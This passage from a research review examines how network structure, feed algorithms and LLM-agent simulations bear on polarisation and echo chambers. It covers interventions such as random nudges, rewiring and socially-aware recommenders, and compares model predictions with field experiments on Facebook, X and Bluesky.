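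The conclusion about the random network is doubtful, because disagreement also rises when opinions spread out across the whole population. If opinions were scattered over the network at random, disagreement would roughly equal the variance and rise by the same amount. On the random network, variance rose by 0.936 but disagreement by only 0.164, so neighbours became more alike relative to the population. The neighbour correlation also rose more there than on the small-world network. The random network probably made echo chambers smaller but didn't prevent them.

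The comparison with equations is also limited, because neither equation can move opinions beyond their initial range. Wang and colleagues treat the rise in variance among language-model agents as a sign of realism that the numerical models lack, but a reinforcement equation would have been a better test of whether polarisation requires language.

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, repeated the language-model runs five times per network, again with GPT-4o-mini. The scale-free result held up well, with variance up by 0.590, disagreement down by 0.362 and neighbour correlation up by 0.579. But the small-world and random networks now gave similar results. Variance rose by 0.520 in the small-world network and 0.460 in the random one, disagreement by 0.023 and 0.048, and neighbour correlation by 0.296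 and 0.353. The original contrast between these two networks may therefore have been largely due to chance.

They then varied which neighbours agents heard on the scale-free network, which gives some indirect evidence about the hidden update rule. Opinion variance started at about 2.13 and ended at 2.72 when agents heard similar neighbours, 2.43 when they heard random ones and 1.80 when they heard opposing ones. If GPT-4o-mini agents moved away from distant opinions, hearing opposing neighbours should have increased the variance, so the decrease is evidence against repulsion. Although opinions became more moderate when agents heard opposing neighbours, they were no less sorted, since the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41, compared with 0.38 when agents heard similar ones.

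### Hubs without a complex feed algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used language models to study how a network forms. They built 500 users from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and had GPT-4o-mini add details such as occupations and hobbies. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. That user's feed contained five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Feeds were not initially tailored to users' politics. Users' party loyalties never changed, so the simulation shows how partisans sort themselves but not how people become partisan.

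Over five runs, the E–I index (the share of ties between groups minus the share within them) averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of follows crossed party lines (q = 0.08). Attention was very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.

More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. Larooij and Törnberg see this as a sign that platforms amplify extreme voices. The evidence is weak, though, and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

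Reposting and following together create the hubs. A repost shows the author's post to the reposter's followers, some of whom then follow the author. The author's next post reaches more people and gets more reposts, which bring more followers. In the base version, a widely reposted post is also more likely to appear among the popular posts in strangers' feeds. A small early advantage can therefore grow into a very large audience. Since agents mostly follow their own party, that audience is largely one-sided, much like the separate audiences that let stubborn hubs divide a population in the averaging models.

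The researchers tested six interventions, each with five runs, and deliberately made them stronger than a commercial platform would probably accept. The first four in the table change only the five posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

| Intervention | Most followers | Most reposts | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Show newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Gini coefficient falls from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts; partisans gain a larger advantage |
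| Show fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect on party sorting or the partisan advantage |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change on any measure |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Follows across party lines rise from about 8% to 13%; partisans lose much of their advantage; inequality rises slightly |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | Average number of followers rises from 6.9 to 8.4 |
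| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Average number of followers falls to 6.1; inequality rises slightly |

None of the interventions solved all three problems, and the two most effective ones each made something worse. The gain in follows across party lines is also uncertain, because the empathy-based feed's average E–I index was −0.74, and one of the five base runs without any intervention reached the same value.

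Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems come mainly from reposting and following, not from feed algorithms. Their explanation fits the sorting by party, which a chronological feed did not reduce, but it fits the hubs less well. Half of the base feed was chosen by a simple algorithm that still rewarded engagement by favouring popular posts, and replacing those posts with recent ones cut the largest audience by almost three quarters.

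Who the hubs are may matter less. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 100 agents with fixed stances on AI regulation. They kept the number of ties at each network position the same, but gave the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation, opponents, a mixture or random agents, and ran each version 30 times. With supporters as hubs, 76% of reposts and replies stayed within one side, compared with 69% with opponents as hubs. But assortativity, which subtracts the within-group contact expected by chance, did not differ significantly. The choice of hubs probably changed how much each side took part in conversations more than it changed agents' preference for their own side.

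Initial homophily had a clearer effect. When Ye and colleagues raised the correlation between connected agents' stances from at most 0.10 to at least 0.22, the assortativity of reposts and replies rose from 0.14 to 0.29. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. Neither test could measure changes in opinion, because the agents' stances were fixed.

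### Mixing equations and language models

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, put equation-based and language-model agents in the same network. A share α of the agents followed Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, and the rest used a language model, Microsoft's Phi-4. Each simulation had 50 agents, whose original opinions came from Reddit comments about gun control or abortion. A separate program scored the language-model agents' posts from −1 to +1, so the model did not have to rate its own opinion.

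After each round, every agent dropped its old ties and linked to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own original opinion. Each result below is the average of 30 runs. Normalised modularity is modularity minus the average for networks with the same degrees but randomly shuffled ties. This correction matters because, for gun control at α = 1, even the shuffled networks had a modularity of 0.336.

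| α | Variance, gun control | Normalised modularity, gun control | Variance, abortion | Normalised modularity, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all language models) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 1 (all equations) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Like-minded clusters formed in every mixture of agents, but they were weakest among language-model agents, whose opinions were also less polarised. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these agents hold less firmly to their original opinions. In the first exchange, all agents move towards the middle. Rewiring then surrounds them with others close to their original opinions. Equation agents give 23% to 41% of the weight to their original opinions and the rest to these neighbours, so they end up near where they started. Language-model agents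 see their original statements in every prompt but move only part of the way back.

Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with language-model agents becoming more polarised than agents using anchored averaging. One likely reason is that the ties in Wang's network were fixed, so averaging exposed agents to mixed opinions and pulled them together. The same equation preserves disagreement under the rewiring rule. The two studies also used different language models, prompts and measures of opinion, so they can't show whether language in general increases or decreases polarisation.

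The simulations started from scale-free, random or small-world networks with nearly the same average degree. The type of network made no detectable difference to polarisation or to social cost, a measure that combines disagreement with neighbours and distance from one's original opinion. This is because the rewiring rule uses only opinions, so it replaces the whole starting network after one update. The original ties can affect later rounds only through the opinions they produced in that first update.

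However, a lack of detectable differences doesn't prove that the networks are equivalent. When Jiang and colleagues tested for equivalence using the cost measure, they could establish it only at α = 1. In populations with language-model agents, results varied too much between runs to establish equivalence. The lack of detectable differences also depends on agents replacing all their ties every round, which real users don't do. If a platform changed only a few ties at a time, its existing communities and hubs could influence opinions for much longer.

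### What the language model brings with it

Changing the language model can change the result even if the network and feed stay the same. Sarangi and colleagues ran a version of Wang's simulation with Twitter-like posts, replies and likes. With GPT-4o-mini agents, the final opinion variance was 2.99 and the neighbour correlation was 0.41. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, opinions spread out, but agents did not end up among others who agreed with them. The variance was 2.61 and the neighbour correlation was −0.11, not far from its starting value of about −0.20.

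Some of the agents' apparently psychological behaviour comes from the prompt. When Sarangi and colleagues removed a reminder of the agent's previous opinion, the final variance in opinions with GPT-4o-mini fell from 2.99 to 2.70, and opinions moved more than twice as much per step. In an equation-based model, an agent's attachment to its previous opinion would be an explicit parameter, but here it is partly a side effect of how the researchers present the agent's memory. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, in which networks of language-model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias.

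The layout of a prompt can change how language-model agents behave. Ye and colleagues had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other, and described the same strategic personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. The cooperation rate differed between the two layouts by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Echo-chamber results may not be as sensitive to layout, but these differences show why agreement between two models is not enough to rule out such sensitivity.

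A more specific concern for studies of polarisation is that a language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may produce a stereotype, which would avoid the other party more than real voters do. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models have social biases. Their test with hidden biographies doesn't resolve this concern, because posts can still reveal a user's politics. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's. A simulation may therefore include too few of the unusual partisans who would follow someone from the other side.

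Other biases could make simulations show less hostility than real networks do. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that language-model agents have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and produce content with limited diversity. Models have also been trained on text about social media, possibly including descriptions of echo chambers. Critics cited by Sarangi and colleagues therefore question whether the patterns emerge from interactions between agents or repeat the training data.

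Wang and colleagues report single estimates, and Larooij and Törnberg ran each condition only five times, so chance could considerably affect both sets of results. Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem by completing 540 runs, but they used one language model, one prompt design and the same 50 sampled opinions for each topic. Their small margins of error are therefore weak evidence of what another model or sample of users would do. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their base simulation with versions of Llama and DeepSeek and found the same overall patterns, which makes the sorting and unequal attention more credible.

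Comparisons with people are more useful but still limited. Li and colleagues simulated 13,835 users with GPT-4o-mini and added news posts to their feeds. Attention to news rose by a similar amount, relative to the increase in exposure, to that in a field experiment with people. However, the simulation measured likes, reposts and other actions, while the field experiment measured news watching. Moving two added news posts close to the top of a 40-post feed raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of the agents' actions, but this result had no such human comparison. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but such a large effect may partly come from how the model processes a long prompt. If so, simulations of this kind could greatly overstate the influence of a feed's ranking algorithm.

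## Which strategies reduce polarisation in the models, and when do they backfire?

Most simulated remedies expose people to opinions unlike their own. Some add brief random contacts, some change lasting ties, some give the recommender a different goal, and some act on particular accounts. Nearly all reduce polarisation in the model their inventors chose, often with only a small intervention, but several would probably fail under a different update rule.

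### A few random contacts

Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2022), in *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges*, added a nudge to the reinforcement model of Baumann and colleagues, in which agents prefer contacts with similar opinions. With probability p, an active agent picks a contact completely at random, and otherwise it picks by similarity as before. The probability that agent i contacts agent j becomes

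$$\tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{p}{N-1} + (1-p)\,P_{ij}$$

where N is the number of agents and $P_{ij}$ the original probability. A platform could do this without knowing anyone's opinion.

At settings that normally produce two camps (K = 3, a = 3, β = 3), a nudge of p = 0.01, or about one random contact in a hundred, was enough to merge the two peaks in the distribution of opinions into one and to blend the two clusters in the contact network. Above roughly p = 0.01, however, the whole population usually moved to one side, which rarely or never happened at lower values. The useful range of p is therefore narrow.

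Stronger nudging can't make everyone neutral because it changes whose opinions enter the sum of social influences in the reinforcement equation but leaves K and a unchanged. While the camps are equal, random contacts from the two sides cancel out. But a neutral population is unstable at these settings, because Ka multiplied by the average number of others an agent hears per round (about 0.6) is 5.4, well above 1. Any small majority grows, and random contacts spread its leaning to everyone. Once all agents lean the same way, their influences no longer cancel. At p = 1 the model is identical to one without homophily, which Baumann and colleagues had already found to radicalise in one direction.

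It is harder to explain why such a small nudge is enough. If half of the random contacts cross between camps, p = 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the mixing q. By the earlier calculation for two fixed communities, camps with these settings should withstand a shared drift up to q = 0.35, or p = 0.7. The results probably differ because agents here don't belong to fixed communities. An agent that drifts across neutral starts to contact the other camp, so its old camp no longer pulls it back. Opinions can also still spread widely around a single peak, so a single peak doesn't mean that agents agree.

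To avoid one-sided radicalisation, Pal and colleagues suggest nudging only part of the population. They varied the strength of the nudge and the share of people nudged, and looked for the lowest total of two measures: polarisation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of one-sided runs. Adding these gives the two harms equal weight, which is a value judgement. The best combinations paired stronger nudges with smaller shares of the population.

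*Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) describes an earlier method that exposes agents to a random sample of the population's opinions without changing their contacts. This method also merges the two opinion peaks, but Pal and colleagues object that it widens the distribution and so produces more extreme opinions. The 2021 paper warns that encouraging random connections may not be enough. This concern is reasonable where people can unfollow one another, since random follows did not prevent closed clusters in simulations by Sasahara and colleagues.

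### Recommending people who differ

Cinus and colleagues tested three corrections to Personalized PageRank, the follow recommender based on random walks. Each correction had a set probability of replacing a suggested account with a different one. The first chose the replacement at random, the second chose a popular account, and the third favoured accounts whose opinions differed more from the user's. Replacing a small share of suggestions was enough to reverse the recommender's effect on both echo chambers and the controversy score. Choosing by difference of opinion worked best. Popular accounts did slightly worse than random ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that celebrities are good at breaking up echo chambers.

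The most effective correction may also be the hardest to carry out. Cinus and colleagues point out that users are more likely to follow a celebrity than a random stranger, and perhaps least likely to follow someone who disagrees with them.

The neighbour correlation can also fall without anyone changing their mind. In the bounded-confidence version of the test, agents ignore opinions more than 0.2 away from their own on a scale from 0 to 1. If opinions are evenly spread, about 36% of accounts chosen at random are close enough to influence an agent, compared with about 10% of accounts chosen with probability proportional to their difference in opinion from the agent. Ties to the other accounts make neighbourhoods look more diverse without influencing anyone.

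This problem appears in Mihaila's thesis, which tested recommendations from node2vec, a method that uses random walks to learn which agents have similar positions in a network. Mihaila reordered the suggestions to favour either pairs with different opinions or pairs from different communities, then added the top suggestions to 350 artificial networks and ran ten rounds of each opinion model.

Under averaging, favouring different opinions reduced polarisation more than favouring different communities, but the effects were small. Mean distance from neutral changed by 0.003 to 0.025, where evenly spread opinions would score 0.25. Under bounded confidence, favouring different opinions slightly increased polarisation, which Mihaila again attributes to agents ignoring neighbours whose opinions are too far from their own. Favouring different communities reduced polarisation under both rules, probably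 because another community often contains some people the agent will listen to. Both methods made node2vec less accurate at predicting ties that Mihaila had hidden from it, and favouring different communities reduced accuracy more.

### Rewiring towards opponents

Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth (2023), in *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action*, simulated 1,089 agents with opinions between −1 (refusing to conserve a shared resource) and +1 (full cooperation). Most agents started on the negative side. Two camps formed, and then one slowly absorbed the other. New ties to agents on the opposite side sped up this absorption compared with a network whose ties never change. Random new ties sped it up less, and new ties to agents on the same side slowed it down. It made little difference whether the new contact was a friend of a friend or came from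 another community.

The result depends on the model's slight bias towards cooperation. When an agent meets a neighbour, the program adds 0.6 times the agent's opinion, about 0.5 times the neighbour's, and 0.05 for a social environment that favours cooperation. A total above +0.1 moves the agent towards +1, a total below −0.1 moves it towards −1, and anything in between has a mixed effect. Without random noise, when a cooperator at +1 meets a refuser at −1, the cooperator's total is 0.15 and it stays at +1, while the refuser's total is −0.05 and it moves to 0.

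If the environment's influence were zero instead of 0.05, neither would move. If it were −0.05, the cooperator would give way, and the same rewiring would make refusal spread faster. More contact between the camps therefore helps whichever side the environment favours.

Rewiring towards opponents shortened the polarised period but did not lower its peak. In the successful runs everyone ended at +1, so the population agreed but was no less extreme than before. Frei and colleagues also assume that ties between opponents last as long as any others, which they call a strong assumption.

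### A planner with a small budget

In *Towards Consensus*, Rácz and Rigobon (2022) let a central planner add an average of one new tie per agent. Agents followed the anchored-averaging rule, with weight 1 on their original opinion and on each tie. The planner could add ties at random, connect the most weakly linked parts of the network using only its structure, or use everyone's opinions to choose the ties expected to reduce polarisation fastest.

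The table gives the standard deviation before the change, converted to a scale from −1 to +1, and the fall in summed squared distance from the average opinion.

| Network | Standard deviation before | Random ties | Structure only | Opinions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.35 | 40% | 59% | 78% |
| Two artificial communities | 0.12 | 27% | 49% | 50% |
| Scale-free | 0.08 | 21% | 28% | 64% |
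| Twitter | 0.03 | 39% | 55% | 88% |
| Random | 0.03 | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Reddit | 0.006 | 34% | 75% | 89% |

The earlier formula for anchored agents nearly reproduces the result for two communities. Each agent starts with about 2.5 ties to the other side, and the communities' original opinions average ±0.67, so the communities should settle at 0.67/(1 + 2 × 2.5), or ±0.11. One more tie to the other side per agent lowers this to ±0.08, and each further tie lowers it by less.

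Knowing only the network's structure helped the planner little on the random and scale-free networks, which have no clear border between communities to bridge. Rácz and Rigobon also argue that hubs dampen the planner's effect, because one extra tie barely changes an agent that already has hundreds. This is plausible, but a planner who knew everyone's opinions still reduced polarisation more on the scale-free network than on the one with two communities. The difference may be partly because the budget was 10% of existing ties on the scale-free network and only 4% on the two-community network.

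The percentages for Twitter and Reddit are less impressive than they look, because the agents nearly agreed from the start, as they did in Chitra and Musco's simulations of the same networks. The result for the political blogs is more convincing, since adding 611 ties to the existing 16,717 reduced the standard deviation of opinions from 0.35 to 0.16. But the planner often connects people who strongly disagree, and Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that their update rule can only draw those people's opinions together.

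### Giving the recommender a different goal

A recommender can also account for how users influence one another. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) simulates 600 users and 50 content creators with opinions on two topics. Users respond to their friends and to the content they choose, but remain partly attached to their original opinions. Creators gradually adapt to their audiences.

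An ordinary recommender in this model looks for content closest to the user's opinion. Schüepp and colleagues prove that, if users have no friends and creators never change, each user stays with the first creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's opinion. Their alternative looks for content closest to a different target:

$$r_i = \text{average opinion of everyone within } d \text{ steps of influence on user } i$$

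The recommender offers the user the five creators nearest to a target opinion, and the user chooses one. The target is an average that includes the user's own opinion. At d = 0 it is the user's opinion alone. At d = 1 the average also includes the people who directly influence the user, and at higher values of d it includes people who influence them in turn.

Schüepp and colleagues measured clustering by how much closer users were to their own opinion cluster than to the next one, and satisfaction by how close the chosen content was to the user's opinion. Both fell as d rose. At d = 3, clustering dropped sharply while satisfaction stayed high, but at d = 6 satisfaction was much lower. The simulation doesn't measure clicks, time on the platform or how many users leave, so it can't show what a company would lose by raising d.

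A value of 3 probably works well because ties in this network mostly connect users with similar opinions. Three steps reach a wide range of people around the user, while six reach so many that nearly everyone gets content close to the population's average.

The same setting might do little in a network with separate communities. Suppose two large camps hold opinions of +x and −x, with q = 0.05. Only about 14% of three-step paths end on the other side, so the target for a user at +x is still about 0.73x. With complete separation, the target is the average of the user's own camp. The recommender would then make each camp more uniform and leave the distance between them unchanged.

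Using more steps would help, but it would also lower satisfaction more. More ties between users also reduced clustering in the simulations, even with the ordinary recommender.

### Removing hubs and bridges

*Node Removal Effect on Polarization in Social Networks* (Popp, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested how removing particular accounts affects polarisation. Each network had two communities of 50 agents, one with opinions slightly below 0.5 and the other slightly above, on a scale from 0 to 1. Popp removed five agents at a time, choosing either bridges between the communities, hubs with nearly all their ties inside one community, or random agents for comparison.

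Agents followed the biased-assimilation rule of Dandekar and co-workers, which gives more weight to views an agent already favours. At Popp's main settings, the rule has a simple form:

$$\frac{x_i(t+1)}{1-x_i(t+1)} = \left(\frac{x_i(t)}{1-x_i(t)}\right)^{b} \times \frac{\bar{x}_i(t)}{1-\bar{x}_i(t)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average opinion of agent i's neighbours, and the bias b is 1.05. An agent with opinion 0.6 moves only to 0.605 if its neighbours average 0.5, but to 0.70 if they average 0.6. Most of the change therefore comes from like-minded neighbours.

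The table shows the average change in the number of rounds until opinions stopped moving, compared with random removal. The real networks are small samples from VK, a Russian social network.

| Networks | Rounds after random removal | Bridges removed | Hubs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial | 34.5 | −7.7 | +2.7 |
| 1,094 from VK | 41.4 | −1.6 | +4.9 |

Removing bridges sped up polarisation, and removing hubs delayed it. Both effects may come largely from changes in mixing. Removing a bridge also removes many ties between communities, which lowers q for those who remain, while removing a community hub mostly removes ties within the community, which raises q. Popp suggests that bridges mattered less in the VK networks because these have more alternative routes between communities.

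These are delays, however, and Popp deliberately chose settings where the networks were likely to polarise anyway. Results also varied widely between networks. When Popp raised the bias to 1.15, the hub effect in the VK networks vanished (−0.05 rounds), although removing bridges still sped up polarisation by 1.1 rounds. The hubs weren't extremists or stubborn agents, so we can't infer much from the experiment about banning influencers with extreme views.

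A platform could promote accounts that set a moderate example instead of removing influential ones. Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, found that making such accounts more visible could prevent and reverse polarisation. Their model includes repulsion, because agents try to resemble their in-group and differ from their out-group. An agent's in-group is everyone whose opinion is closer than average to its own, and its out-group is everyone else.

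Other interventions did less well. Drawing attention to neglected topics and penalising violations of existing norms often prevented polarisation but were worse at reversing it. Adjusting the range of acceptable opinions had little effect and could even trigger polarisation. In one set of simulations, a narrow range led to runaway polarisation, an intermediate one promoted consensus, and a wide one allowed two camps to form within its limits. Even the best interventions left some hidden extremism when agents held different opinions under different identities.

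### If distant opinions repel

If agents can repel each other, whether the other strategies still reduce polarisation depends mostly on how far apart the opinions of the agents they connect are. Suppose a planner connects two agents with opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under averaging, they move closer together. Under the attraction-repulsion rule of Axelrod and colleagues, with tolerance and responsiveness both set to 0.25, the first agent moves away from the second, to 0.2, after one meeting.

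| Strategy | Why it works in its own model | Likely effect with repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Random contacts | Contacts from the other camp offset those from one's own | Harmful once camps are further apart than the tolerance |
| Suggesting or adding ties between people who strongly disagree | Distant neighbours attract, or at least make the network more diverse | Most harmful, since it selects the pairs that repel most |
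| Rewiring towards opponents | Opponents persuade, with help from the environment | Harmful, especially if the ties last |
| Suggesting people from other communities | Some of them hold similar views | Depends on how far apart the communities are |
| Socially-aware recommender | Content lies between the user's opinion and the wider network's | Safer at low d than at high d |
| Protecting bridges | Contact between communities slows their separation | Harmful once the communities repel each other |
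| Promoting influential moderates | Klingborg and colleagues tested it with repulsion | Helpful in that model |

For populations with repulsion, Axelrod and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of most of these strategies. In their model, strictly limiting exposure to dissimilar views prevented rapid polarisation, and when agents held opinions on two topics, limiting exposure on one was enough. Even a slight attraction of agents to their own preferred positions helped. Under anchored averaging, though, contact reduces division, so limiting exposure would preserve it.

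A platform that doesn't know which rule its users follow could connect people who differ moderately. Rácz and Rigobon suggest, for future work, a version in which the planner considers only pairs close enough to attract each other. If everyone averages, such ties would reduce disagreement more slowly than ties between opposites. But they would still have an effect under bounded confidence, and they wouldn't cause repulsion. They can't join two camps that have already moved too far apart, unless some people remain in between.

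## Do the predictions hold on real platforms?

To choose between these strategies, a platform would need to know how its users react to opposing views, what its recommender selects, and how its network is structured. Keijzer and Mäs (2022) argue in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* that knowing only one of these isn't enough. The same personalised feed increases polarisation in models where like-minded people reinforce one another's views, but decreases it in models where people reject distant opinions, because it keeps opponents apart. Keijzer and Mäs therefore criticise both those who blame personalisation for polarisation and those who call its effects too weak to matter.

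Researchers have measured parts of all three. Their results cast doubt on some common modelling assumptions, especially that feeds mostly show people opinions they already agree with. But these studies hardly test the predictions about whole networks.

### How people respond to distant opinions

Keijzer and Mäs describe two field experiments that seem to contradict each other. In one, seeing content from the other political side made people less hostile to that side but didn't change their opinions. In the other, seeing content far from their own views made people more extreme, as models with repulsion predict.

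Keijzer, Mas and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, recruited respondents on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after showing them arguments from different ideological positions. Respondents generally moved towards the arguments, and the response depended on how similar they thought the source was to themselves. The evidence for repulsion was weak and appeared only when disagreement was very large. In a simulation based on these estimated responses, showing agents more opposing views reduced polarisation.

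Repulsion between people with very distant opinions could still widen the gap between existing camps, but it couldn't create camps from a population of moderates. For example, if people reject only opinions more than 1.6 away from their own on a scale from −1 to +1, two equally extreme opposing camps must already be beyond ±0.8 before contact drives them further apart.

Some apparent repulsion may also arise because researchers don't know whose posts people read. Suppose a user at 0 has three friends at −0.4 and one at +0.8, so the friends' average is −0.1. If the user reads only the +0.8 friend's post and moves to +0.2, a researcher who assumes the user read all four friends' posts will record a move away from the friends' average.

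In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) fitted models in which people respond to at most one source at a time, and often to none. Allowing for at least one of these habits improved predictions on 14 of 15 datasets, usually by far more than changing the update rule did. In more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether influence is proportional to the distance between opinions.

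A model that leaves out inattention underestimates influence. If people respond to one post in four and move 40% of the way towards it, the model will estimate that they move 10% of the way towards every post. Under plain averaging, this error mainly affects how much opinions fluctuate on their way to consensus, but under bounded confidence the size of the steps can change the final number of camps.

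These fits can't show whether mutual reinforcement occurs. All five update rules that Thompson and colleagues compared predict no social influence between two people who already agree, whereas under reinforcement those two people would make each other's opinions more extreme. Keijzer and Mäs find ample support for reinforcement in research on persuasive arguments, but most of it comes from face-to-face discussion. Short posts may not contain enough argument to have the same effect.

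### Ten minutes on an artificial platform

Donkers and Ziegler also recruited 122 experienced social media users to spend ten minutes each on their artificial platform with 30 agents discussing universal basic income. The agents were either moderate or polarised, and the recommendations favoured supporters, opponents or neither. This gave six conditions with about 20 participants each.

Participants noticed the difference in tone, rating the polarised discussion as more emotional (by 1.53 standard deviations), more focused on groups (0.73) and less uncertain (1.26). This is good evidence that people perceive the language model's posts as intended. Participants also wrote fewer comments in the polarised discussion, 0.28 on average compared with 0.77 in the moderate one. In the simulations with the most argumentative agents, by contrast, moderately divided populations had interacted least.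 The comparison with the simulations is loose, because most participants were moderates and had no allies among the polarised agents.

The study offers less support for the update rule. Polarisation in the discussion affected how much participants' opinions changed, but none of the measured perceptions, such as emotionality or bias, explained the effect. Donkers and Ziegler suggest that people respond to the general climate of a discussion without consciously evaluating each message, but their update rule has no term for this response.

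Polarised arguments against basic income made participants more opposed to it, while polarised arguments in favour had no comparable effect. Donkers and Ziegler attribute this to a preference for the status quo, but their equation predicts a similar asymmetry. Participants started neutral to slightly negative, and in the simulations even a slight leaning to one side made extreme posts from that side about twice as influential as extreme posts from the other.

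The study didn't vary mixing, the number of influencers or the discovery rate, and ten minutes is too short for a network to reorganise. It therefore doesn't test the simulations' most surprising prediction, that partial mixing is worse than separation.

### Experiments that change the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. They replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones, removed reshared posts, or showed users less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. However, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises the study of chronological feeds for not accounting for them.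 That study may therefore have partly compared chronological feeds with an unusual version of the ranked feed.

A later experiment suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off might have so little effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

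As on Facebook, switching it off did not change users' political attitudes. Switching it on made users more conservative by about 0.1 standard deviations in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Neither change altered affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one.

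Users who switched to the algorithm also started to follow more conservative activists. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched, although this result comes from a much smaller group who had installed a browser extension. The feed recommender had in effect also recommended accounts to follow, and turning it off would not have undone the new follows. However, the people who used the chronological feed at the start had chosen it, so they may respond differently from other users to an algorithm.

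This outcome looks more like Perra and Rocha's simulation of a platform that inserted posts from one side than like the formation of echo chambers, because opinions moved in one direction both in that simulation and on X. On X, though, the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats were barely affected. If a larger sample confirms this, the algorithm widened the gap between the views of the two parties' supporters without making them dislike each other more.

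Changing the tone of a feed has had small effects on people's dislike of the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and co-workers moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during a ten-day experiment. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", and seeing more made them about two degrees colder. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that this is roughly equal to three years of natural change.

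Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election, using one of five alternative ranking algorithms. Across all five, the gap between feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, and the broader index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Only two of the algorithms had a statistically significant effect individually:

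- One moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, which reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations.
- The other added news from reliable and politically diverse sources, which reduced it by 0.044.

The algorithm that only promoted constructive posts had no clear effect, nor did the two that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or would appeal to both parties. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

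A third experiment changed feeds on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, for eight weeks around the same election. According to Northwestern University (2026), ranking posts by engagement increased outrage and political content, and made users worse at judging social norms. But in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, William Brady and co-workers report no detectable change in the extremity of users' opinions on particular issues.

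These experiments show that feeds can affect people, but they are not good evidence for the mechanisms in most simulations. The clearest effects on polarisation concern feelings, while the models simulate opinions, and two people can come to like each other less without changing their opinions. Piccardi's team and Stray's team also changed how hostile the posts in feeds were, but nearly all the update rules in earlier sections depend only on the position a post supports.

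### What the algorithm selects

Simulated feed recommenders usually favour posts close to the user's opinion, but X's algorithm seems to have behaved differently, at least in 2024. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 US users' answers about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed reflected their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them.

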